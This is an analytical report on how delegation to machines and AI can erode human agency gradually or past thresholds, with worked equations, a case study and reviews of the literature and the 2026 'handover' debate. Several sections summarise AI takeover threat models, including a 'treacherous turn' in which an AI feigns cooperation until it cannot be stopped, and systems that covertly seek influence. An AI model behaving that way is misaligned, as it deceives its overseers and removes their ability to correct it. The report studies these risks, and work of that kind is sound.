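# Gradual and threshold-like loss of human agency in socio-technical systems

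## What gradual loss, thresholds and points of no return mean

People have long delegated tasks to machines, and they increasingly delegate decisions too. Delegation here means letting a machine do a task or make a decision that a person otherwise would. This happens in socio-technical systems, which are made up of people, institutions and machines that depend on one another to do something, such as provide air transport or run a stock market. Delegation usually saves time or money, but it can also leave people unable to take the task back. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is gradual or happens at a threshold, and about whether people can undo it. Much of the recent debate is about AI, particularly the "gradual disempowerment" hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps. But the problem is older than this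 debate, and even accounting software can illustrate it.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Until 2008 its accountants tracked the depreciation of clients' buildings, machines and cars largely by hand, which was hard because the country's accounting and tax rules treat depreciation differently. That year the firm bought a program that calculated the depreciation and produced finished tax reports. The accountants then gradually gave up the rest of the job, though nobody had decided that they should. They stopped asking how the program reached its figures, lost interest in keeping up with tax law, and sent reports to the tax office unchecked. In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general system that lacked these functions. Some months later clients and the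 tax agency began to ask about mismatched balance sheets. Nobody had allocated certain depreciation differences, because the old program had done this automatically and the accountants no longer knew about the step. The firm called in consultants from the program's maker, made training compulsory and had its staff work out the old method from stored records. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving again.

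Agency here means the capacity of a person or group to set its own ends and to affect what happens in line with them. This is more demanding than the standard conception in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* explains as the capacity to act intentionally. On one version of that conception, an event is someone's action if it is intentional under some description. For example, if a person turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is also their action, even though they only meant to turn on the light. By that standard the accountants lost no agency, since they filed every report on purpose. But they could no longer get the figures right by their own efforts, or tell when the figures were wrong. This report is concerned with that practical capacity, which comes in degrees.

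A group can have agency that its members lack, and the reverse. The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguishes individual agency from collective agency, in which people pool their knowledge and act together, and proxy agency, in which they get others with the right means to act for them. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping everybody's knowledge current. When that person left, soon after the managers decided to drop the program, the firm lost much of its collective capacity and fell back on proxy agency, since it could still pay consultants. Its managers never lost the power to set the firm's goals. They chose to remove the program without knowing how much the work depended on it. So a group may still control its goals after losing the ability to reach them.

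So delegation alone is not a loss of agency. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved and who should make important decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly points out that people in institutions routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. It scores agency at a given time from 0 to 1 and separately estimates the probability that people avoid losing it permanently, so a low score today can coexist with a fair chance of recovery. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a looser definition that groups delegating key decisions, feeling disempowered and becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under one heading. These do not always occur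 together. In the accounting firm, the accountants' satisfaction with their work improved during the years in which their skills declined.

### Speed, thresholds and reversal

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish how fast a change looks, whether there is a threshold, and whether undoing the cause undoes the effect. At least speed and reversibility vary independently. A room cools gradually when someone turns the heating down, and warms again when they turn it up. Hearing also fades gradually over years beside loud machinery, but quiet does not restore it. Water in a pan boils abruptly and settles once the gas is off, while a plate that falls from the table also breaks abruptly but stays broken.

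A threshold, or tipping point, is a value past which a small further change in a cause produces a disproportionately large change in the outcome. A fast change does not necessarily involve a threshold. A firm that dismisses its whole accounting department in one day immediately loses the capacity to keep accounts, but this is a large effect of a large cause. Change past a threshold can also be slow. An ice sheet takes millennia to collapse after crossing its threshold, though Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, still count the collapse as abrupt because ice sheets take far longer to form. Some changes have no threshold. Dakos (2024) gives the example of pollution that reduces a fish population in proportion to the amount of pollution.

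Whether a threshold implies a lasting change depends partly on how "tipping point" is defined. The term began as a loose metaphor for runaway change past a threshold, and the oldest use that van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016), in *What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?*, could find was in studies of racial segregation. They favour keeping that broad sense. Lenton, Abrams and colleagues (2023), in *Key concepts*, define a tipping point as a threshold beyond which change becomes self-perpetuating, and explicitly allow for tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible. Abrams and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. This definition suits ice sheets well enough, but it is risky for human agency because a researcher who has found a threshold may then seem to have shown that the loss is lasting, which only a separate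 test could show.

The most common link between the two is feedback, an effect that acts back on its own cause and either strengthens it (positive feedback) or weakens it (negative feedback). In the accounting firm, reliance on the program made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention and lost skill. As they lost skill, the task became more burdensome and they needed the program more. Positive feedback makes a small change grow by itself only if each trip around the loop multiplies the change by a factor g greater than 1. If g is below 1, the change dies out.

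### A worked example of hysteresis

One short equation contains all of these ideas:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Let x measure how much an office relies on its program. When x is well below zero, the accountants do the work with the program's help; when x is well above zero, the program does the work and the accountants pass on the results. Let r be the outside pressure to rely on the program. Heavy workloads and complicated tax law raise r, and compulsory training and checking lower it. The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes. The term x on the right is the positive feedback. Above zero, reliance leads to more reliance, and below zero, practice leads to more practice. The term −x³ is a negative feedback that becomes strong at the extremes, because the amount of work to hand over or keep is limited. The equation is a textbook illustration with arbitrary units. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues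 drew their feedback loops as a diagram and fitted no numbers to them.

A stable state is a value of x at which change stops and to which x returns after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which x reaches that state. Lenton and colleagues compare this to tilting back on a chair: after a small push the chair returns upright, after a larger one it falls over, and the balance point in between is the boundary of the two basins. The calculation for the office gives the following results.

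| Pressure r | Stable states of x | Boundary between basins |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.32 | none |
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 and 1.13 | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | none |

x stops changing when r = x³ − x. This curve turns at x = −0.577, where r is about 0.385, and at x = 0.577, where r is about −0.385. The system has two stable states only when r is between those two values.

As r rises slowly from −1, reliance increases from −1.32 to −1 when r is 0, and is still below −0.5 when r reaches 0.385. At that value the lower stable state meets the boundary of its basin and both disappear, so x jumps to about 1.15. If the managers then bring r back to 0.38, reliance barely falls. At r = 0 the office still relies heavily on the program, though it relied on it very little at the same pressure before the jump. x drops back, to about −1.15, only when r falls to about −0.385. This is hysteresis,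 in which returning a cause to its old value does not return the system to its old state. Lakes choked by algae behave the same way, and Abrams and colleagues note that clearing them typically means cutting nutrients far below the level at which the algae first took over.

The width of the gap depends on the strength of the positive feedback, which is a in the equation dx/dt = r + ax − x³. The two thresholds are 0.77 apart when a = 1 and 0.27 apart when a = 0.5. When a = 0 the gap closes, leaving a steep but reversible response. Moving r from −0.001 to 0.001 then takes x from −0.1 to 0.1, a hundred times as far, and moving r back returns x to where it was. When a = −1 the response is smooth and has no threshold. In these terms, an office that keeps its staff practised lowers a as well as r.

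We cannot tell from the evidence whether the accounting firm crossed such a threshold. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, beginning in late 2016, when the skills had already gone, and nobody had measured those skills while they were declining. A smooth decline would have produced the same story. The case does show that recovery took much more than a return to the old tools. The firm needed training, consultants and well over a year of painful work.

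Random shocks and change that is too fast can also push a system past a boundary. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish both from tipping caused by a slow rise in pressure. With the values in the table, a shock that adds 0.5 to x does no lasting harm at r = 0, because x is then −0.5 and slides back to −1. At r = 0.3 the same shock takes x past −0.34 and the office tips, though pressure is still below 0.385. The unexpected departure of the one person who understands the task could be such a shock. Speed matters when the stable state itself moves. In their simplest model, a system recovers from disturbances at rate m while its stable state moves at speed v. The system trails the stable state by v/m, and it tips if that lag exceeds the distance it can safely stray. An office might therefore cope with a new program introduced over five years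 but tip if the same program arrived in five months.

There is unlikely to be a single critical level of automation. Abrams and colleagues observe that the Amazon forest might survive losing half its trees in one climate but collapse after losing a fifth in another. In an office, the critical level would presumably depend on staff turnover, training and the difficulty of the work.

### Path dependence, lock-in and points of no return

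Hysteresis is one form of path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on earlier events, including accidents, and on their order. At r = 0 the equation alone does not determine whether the office has skilled accountants, because that also depends on the office's earlier state. Other forms of path dependence can occur without a pressure that rises and falls. In the economist Brian Arthur's model of adoption, for instance, chance early choices can decide which of two competing technologies takes the whole market.

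Lock-in is a condition in which leaving an established arrangement takes more money or effort than the people in it can or will spend. Unlike hysteresis, it depends on people's means and willingness. The accounting firm was not locked in, because it could afford the consultants and the months of retraining, and its managers insisted on the change even when the accountants pleaded for automatic functions in the new system. A smaller firm that had lost as much skill might have been locked in, forced to keep the program on whatever terms its maker set.

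A point of no return is the moment after which the people concerned can no longer reverse a change, whether or not they notice it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, uses the phrase more narrowly, for the time after which people trying to reduce the risks of AI can no longer do much about them. A point of no return can be far in time from the crossing of a threshold. Suppose r settles at 0.395, barely past the threshold. Reliance then takes about 23 units of time to move from −1 to 1, compared with about 2 if r had settled at 1. At its slowest, it moves by 0.01 units per unit of time, so anyone watching would see a gradual drift.

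During that drift the managers can still turn back. If they can cut r to 0, the cut works as long as x is below 0. If they can only cut r to 0.3, they have to do it earlier, before x passes −0.34. If they can force r below −0.385, as the accounting firm in effect did by removing the program, the equation has no point of no return. The point of no return therefore depends on what people can still do, and it can't be seen in the movement of x, which passes −0.34 or 0 as smoothly as any other value. It would be even harder to see in a real office. The reports, which were the one thing everybody looked at, were correct for as long as the program ran, so they didn't show what was happening to the skills.

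O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, define the idea precisely with a model of plants and grazing animals. The grazers thrive if plant growth speeds up slowly and die out if it speeds up too fast. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek compare a lasting increase in plant growth with one that reverses. At a "point of return", the grazers would die out if the increase lasted, but the reversal saves them. At a "point of no return", they die out either way, in some cases because they collapse before the increase reaches its peak. In "return tipping", the system would have survived the increase, but the reversal tips it. The accounting firm is a loose parallel, because its reports went wrong only after the managers had taken the program away.

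An abrupt change may be easy to reverse if whatever people need to go back has not had time to decay. An office that moves all its depreciation work to a program on Monday has changed more in a day than the accounting firm's staff did in most years. If the program proves unsatisfactory by Friday, the accountants can resume the work themselves, because they still remember the tax rules and the old spreadsheets still open.

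## Arguments for slow drift, sudden loss and deliberate handover

An early argument for slow loss appears in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire by the English novelist Samuel Butler. Three of its chapters present "The Book of the Machines", a fictional treatise that persuaded a country to destroy most of its machines. The treatise argues that people improve machines because each improvement is profitable, and that anyone who neglects them loses out to those who don't. By the time people see where this leads, so many lives depend on machines that giving them all up at once would kill most of the population. Even so, the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

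The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar argument without the satire in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He describes a "drift" in which many separate decisions have effects that nobody intended. Each new technology requires other changes to support it, and people gradually adjust their goals to suit the means they have. Winner suggested taking some technologies out of use for a while to find out how much people depended on them, as the accounting firm unintentionally did when it dropped its depreciation program.

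A series of reasonable steps may lead to an outcome nobody wants. That outcome is impossible to undo only if each step also makes going back harder, either by increasing the effort or money it takes or by using up the means to do so.

### How small steps could become permanent

The most detailed recent version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they make six claims:

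1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
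5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others.
6. If they become misaligned together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

People could gradually lose influence over firms and governments even if no AI seeks power. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore make what people want, largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of the income. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need to please its citizens than one that taxes them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have the same effect. Firms and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.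 People also have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon make worthless, so human ability can decline before automation arrives.

People also might not feel the loss as it happened. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before AI can do every task, so anyone judging by wages would think things were going well for much of that time.

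The six claims do not include a separate claim that the loss is irreversible. The first four are compatible with recovery, since a government that loses its oil revenue has to tax its citizens again. Mutual reinforcement between systems can make a loss larger and faster, but even a large loss from a small cause may be reversible. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an "existential catastrophe", which they understand as an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential, so their conclusion includes permanence, but they do not argue for it there.

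Their argument for permanence rests on the third claim, about what people lose when systems stop needing them. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts sometimes succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. If AI does the work and staffs the police and the army, a government can ignore strikes and stop revolts before they start. People have then lost both their influence and the means of regaining it. The links between systems (the fifth claim) also make it harder to use an intact system, such as the state, to repair a damaged one, such as the economy.

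If this is right, whether the loss can be reversed depends much more on whether coercion is automated than on whether office work is. A society in which AI did all the accounting and made all the films, but people still staffed the army, would have lost a great deal but would still have the means to get it back.

People might keep their influence by owning the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning about relying on old wealth, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that a whole population of owners would lose power to the AI systems it owned.

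### Slow build-up and sudden collapse

In some accounts, gradual risk can end in a sudden collapse. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which AI causes an abrupt disaster, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms pile up. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, which combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Society could survive any of these alone, but together they slowly reduce its resilience until some triggering event brings an irreversible and possibly quick collapse. Similarly, the office in the earlier worked example became easier to tip with a shock as pressure rose.

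*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also describes both a slow failure and a fast one. Machine learning is good at reaching measurable targets, so it may reduce reported crime without making anyone safer, or raise profits without producing anything useful, and people may slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they actually want. Christiano adds that training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would behave well while doing so helped them gain influence, and could then fail together during a crisis, when society could no longer run without them.

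A gradual loss of control can still be quick by historical standards. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

Those who expect a sudden takeover think that people may not have even that long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), expresses the speed at which an AI system improves as a ratio:

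rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the research, but once the system does most of the research on itself, the effort grows with the system's own ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability then grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, ability grows faster still. The first system to get through this stage might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. If its aims differ from those of its makers, it has reason to cooperate while it is weak and to act on its own aims only once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". On this view, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and attempts to regain control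 fail because the more capable system has planned for them.

Part of this loop already exists. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, the AI company Anthropic stated when it went public in November 2026 that each version of its model Claude directly accelerates the development of the next. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. This shows that the feedback is positive but not how strong it is, because chips, experiments and human checking may limit progress even when code is nearly free.

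The two kinds of argument also need different evidence. Showing that an AI system had no hidden aims would be a good answer to the treacherous turn, but not to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect society to drift even if every AI system does exactly what its users ask.

### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks the gradual accounts are implausible because the people in them put up little resistance. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that strengthens the risk, leave out organised resistance, and assume that AI spreads similarly everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate it differently. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, form groups and act. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.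 American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

Jedlička therefore expects paths that differ between countries, reverse or jump. His most original suggestion is that the jump could come before AI surpasses humans. If enough people expect AI to do so soon, their reaction may redirect its development first. He calls this a "social singularity".

He gives good reasons to expect resistance, but weaker ones to expect that it would restore what people had lost. His historical examples support him less than they first appear to, because he accepts that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before any revolt came, and he does not specify when resistance would win.

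Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and whether the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check. They argue that pressure in one system weakens resistance in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Even a sensible remedy may backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid the proceeds to people who had lost their jobs, those people would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

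On uneven adoption, they argue that a country that limits AI may protect its citizens' influence but fall behind economically, so the strongest economies would be the ones where people had least say. They rely heavily on competition to produce a uniform rollout, rather than simply assuming one. But competition isn't always that strict. Rich countries have kept costly rules on working hours and child labour for generations.

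The precedents for resistance come from societies in which employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues mainly consider what happens when that need has gone, so both sides could be right about different periods. Resistance would be most effective early, when the harm is hardest to see. David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980.

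### Giving up control on purpose

People might also hand over control deliberately. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handoverism" as the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. Someone building AI at a large company told her that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no other once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) existed. She also quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned.

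It is unclear how common this view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, so her estimate is better read as an impression than as a survey result.

The question became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they argue, once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing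 to give it control would be irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy and argued that better or faster decisions would not justify either. He distinguished AI governing society from AI carrying out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He sees great benefits in automating tasks, but thinks people may need to limit automation where it threatens many jobs or where AI builds its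 own successors without adequate supervision. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

Other AI leaders spoke up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei answered that rivals, whom he did not name, used such phrases without building anything substantially different. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", although he has also backed technology meant to help human brains keep up.

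Commentators disagree about how to read Amodei's denial. Williams thinks Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, support the opposite conclusion. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. Amodei and his rivals therefore state much the same position on government itself. The remaining dispute is over how much people can delegate before they no longer govern in practice.

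Amodei's distinction resembles the one between the accounting firm's managers, who always controlled its goals, and its accountants, who lost the ability to reach them. The distinction is real, but it protects people only if they can delegate tasks without losing their power to govern, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A parliament can ban self-driving cars while most adults can still drive. If nobody has learned to drive for thirty years, it still has the legal power to ban them but can hardly use it. A society could therefore lose control gradually as it delegates more tasks, even if it rejects a handover in every vote.

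Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised this possibility a few weeks before the dispute. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views, he imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than its competitors' staff. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems, and across an economy the same incentive could end human control of commerce. Ball warns that wise decisions at every step may still lead to an outcome people don't want, which is close to Butler's argument. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that many people in the industry expect this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

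thezvi makes the strongest case that a handover is inevitable. He opposes one but thinks no AI company has a workable alternative, short of not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to have aligned AI systems monitor and contain misaligned ones. That would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. This is a serious gap in Barak's plan, but it doesn't show that no plan could work.

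Whether people could undo a handover depends on its terms. Governments delegate interest-rate decisions to central banks and can take the power back by changing the law. Giving authority to an AI is also delegation if people keep a working means of recalling it. If they give up that means, the handover is final on the day it takes effect, so it has an obvious date, unlike slow drift. In Alexander's version, which falls somewhere between these, a fully aligned AI might return control when asked, but people would depend on its consent. They would also have to be right about its alignment before they handed over control.

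### Whether a slow loss has a date

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date that matters is the point of no return for people trying to reduce the risk, which may come years before any AI holds political power. Forecasters, in this view, tend to watch for the wrong event. In one of his scenarios, a company has a superhuman AI still safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing progress or keeping them out of positions of power. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so partisan that governments can't take the danger seriously.

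Some reviewers of the essay objected to the idea of a single date. They argued that such a date, like the office's point of no return, depends on the means of intervening, just as the last moment to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. They also argued that influence shrinks by degrees, in ways too complicated to identify one date. Kokotajlo answered that he had tied the date to a particular group and the influence it has now. This addresses the first objection but not the second, and he had conceded in the essay that control might fade over several years or might already be fading.

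The shape of a group's decline in influence determines how much the date of loss depends on the chosen cut-off. If the group's influence halves every five years, it falls to a tenth of today's level after about 17 years and to a hundredth after about 33. Either level could serve as the cut-off, so the date is mostly a choice. If influence instead holds steady for 20 years and then disappears within months, almost any cut-off gives roughly the same date.

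Even a slow loss of agency has a point of no return if it becomes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene now, but that the loss could become effectively irreversible. If people can reverse it today but later lose that ability permanently, there must be a boundary between the two periods. The boundary may be blurred, because "can" is vague and because the chance of success may fall slowly towards zero. It may also lie at different times for different groups. The point of no return would then be a period. Some writers accept this commitment openly. Krook, quoted by Jedlička, predicts both a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy and a tipping point at which humanity loses control. Kulveit and colleagues leave the location of any such thresholds as a question for research.

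The commitment is weaker than it may sound, because the drift itself need not contain a threshold. Let x be society's reliance on AI, and suppose that without resistance it follows dx/dt = 3 − x. Reliance then rises smoothly from 0 towards 3. Suppose also that people can push back with a force of at most 4 − kx, which cannot fall below zero, so that each unit of reliance costs them k units of their ability to resist. While they have any force left, full resistance gives:

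dx/dt = 3 − x − (4 − kx) = (k − 1)x − 1

If k is 0.5, the right-hand side is negative at every level of reliance, so people can turn back at any time. If k is 1.5, it is negative only when x is below 2. Unresisted drift passes that level after about 1.1 units of time, with no abrupt change, and from then on even full resistance can no longer reduce reliance.

The numbers are arbitrary, but Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the size of k, which neither side has estimated. If dependence on AI provokes opposition faster than it weakens that opposition, k is low or even negative and a slow loss remains reversible, whereas k is high if workers, voters and soldiers lose their leverage as AI replaces them.

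## Models of skill loss when people delegate to machines

Several recent models use equations for skill and reliance to describe a loop like the one at the accounting firm, in which delegation erodes skill and lost skill leads to more delegation. The models show which assumptions produce a threshold and which make a loss hard to reverse, but they can't show how people actually behave.

One of the simplest comes from Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. A learner faces a long series of similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest to an AI system. Let s be the learner's skill, where 0 is none and 1 is the best possible performance, and let p be the share of tasks that go to the AI. Skill changes like this:

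ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Dps]

The term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks the learner still does and with the distance from perfect performance, because the learner improves by correcting errors. The term Dps represents forgetting, which grows with the share delegated, the amount of skill there is to lose, and the decay rate D. The factor s(1 − s) slows all change when s is near 0 or 1 and keeps it within that range. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor for mathematical reasons and do not claim that human learning has exactly this form.

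The second equation describes reliance, with A for the AI's skill on the same scale:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

Here (1 − s)² is the learner's expected error on a task and (1 − A)² is the AI's. When the AI does better, the bracket is positive and delegation rises; it falls when the learner does better. The constant κ sets how fast learners respond, and p(1 − p) keeps p between 0 and 1. Learners respond only to current results and ignore how delegation affects their future skill.

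### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose first that a rule fixes p, so that only the first equation matters. Skill then settles where learning balances forgetting:

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Dp)

If D is 2, a learner who delegates 10% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82. The figure is 0.54 at 30%, 0.33 at 50% and 0.05 at 90%. Each level of delegation has one stable level of skill, which the learner reaches from any starting point above zero. Forgetting by itself therefore produces a gradual and reversible loss, in which a small increase in delegation lowers skill slightly and skill recovers if delegation returns to its old level.

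When delegation responds to performance, the same learner can end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation. There is a balance point between these outcomes, where the learner is exactly as good as the AI and delegates just enough to stay that way. By the formula above, the level of delegation at this point is (1 − A)/(1 − A + DA). With D = 2, it is 0.33 when the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.11 when the AI's skill is 0.8.

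This balance is unstable. If delegation rises slightly, practice can no longer keep the learner as good as the AI. The AI then gets better results, so the learner delegates more and practises even less. A slight fall in delegation starts the reverse process. The balance is a saddle point, which the system approaches along one line and moves away from on either side. That line is the boundary between the two basins of attraction. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary is a single curve, and that the delegation needed to tip a learner never falls as skill rises. Beginners therefore tip most easily, since near zero skill even light delegation puts them on the wrong side of the boundary. Experts tip only if they delegate heavily.

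A better AI lowers the boundary above which people end up delegating everything, so they can cross it without changing their behavior. Take a learner with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of tasks. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, the boundary is 33%, and the learner will eventually work alone. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the boundary is 11% for someone with a skill of 0.8 and no higher for someone with a skill of 0.5, so the same learner will end up delegating everything.

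The two cases have the same learner and the same rate of forgetting, so the threshold must come from the feedback between reliance and skill. This is the clearest result in this group of models, and it seems fairly robust. Huang and Vishnoi still found two end states, though mostly by simulation, when they tried versions with several skills, noisy comparisons and an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others. If people overestimate the AI, they delegate according to the skill they think it has, and more starting points lead to low human skill.

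The end states are harder to believe. In the model, learners finish with all their skill or none because the tasks are all alike and people keep shifting work to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, however small the difference. In real jobs, people keep some tasks for reasons other than performance, so outcomes will probably be less extreme.

### Early gains and later losses

Huang and Vishnoi also compare a learner who has an AI with one who doesn't. Both start with the same skill, which is below the AI's. The learner with the AI may do better at first, but the other practises on every task and eventually becomes as good as the AI. From then on, the learner with the AI does worse on average, because they lack practice at the tasks they do themselves and delegate the rest to an AI that is now worse than the unaided learner.

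The advantage therefore ends, at the latest, when the unaided learner catches up. With a starting skill of 0.4, that takes 0.74 units of time if the AI's skill is 0.5, 5.1 units if it is 0.8, and 21.7 units if it is 0.95. People with a better AI may go much longer before their results give them reason for concern.

Early gain followed by later loss occurs on both sides of the boundary, but the loss is permanent only in the low-skill basin. In the high-skill basin, the learner with the AI eventually catches up. A trial in which people do better work with AI and worse work without it therefore fits the model, but it can't show that anyone has crossed a threshold.

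The theorem also assumes that practice eventually makes a person better than the AI. Someone who would never have become that good may lose all their skill without producing worse work, so their results would not reveal that they depend on the AI.

In another version of the model, people learn by studying what the AI produces, which pulls their skill towards the AI's with strength L. Skill under full delegation is then LA/(L + D) instead of zero, where A is the AI's skill. With D = 2 and A = 0.8, this skill is 0.27 if L is 1 and 0.4 if L is 2. Studying the output reduces the loss but does not remove the second end state. It also lowers the skill of anyone who is better than the AI.

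Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to data from real people. They explain how to estimate its constants from records of who delegated which tasks, and illustrate the method with invented data. They also say the proposed mechanism would be in doubt if learners on different sides of the estimated boundary later had similar unaided skill, or if better AI did not lower the boundary.

### A simulated collapse

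Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, study a similar loop in a whole population and reach more alarming conclusions. In the same notation, their equations are:

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

dp/dt = γ(A − s)p(1 − p) + δp²(1 − p)

In the first equation, α is the rate of learning and β is the rate of forgetting. Learning requires practice, slows near mastery and speeds up with existing skill, since people build on what they know. The small number ε, usually 0.01, represents what a person with no skill can still learn from teaching. In the second equation, people delegate more if the AI is better than they are, and γ is how sensitive they are to that difference. The last term is social pressure of strength δ, which makes people delegate more when others do.

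If a rule fixes the level of delegation, these equations also give a single stable level of skill. With the paper's standard values of 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β, skill settles at about 0.75 when p is 0.3, at 0.41 when p is 0.5 and at 0.1 when p is 0.62. Skill declines more steeply than in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but still without a jump. The equations produce two end states only when delegation responds to skill.

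Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps to find out when they would tip, with random variation and an AI that was unavailable in 5% of steps. At the start, everyone had a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. When the AI's skill was below 0.80, average human skill stayed above 0.80. Average human skill ended at 0.59 when the AI's skill was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. Park and colleagues conclude that the critical threshold is an AI skill of about 0.85.

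The simulated curve falls most steeply at an AI skill of 0.85, but nothing special happens in the equations there. The state in which people keep full skill and delegate nothing is stable for any AI skill below 1. It becomes unstable only at 1, when the saddle merges with it.

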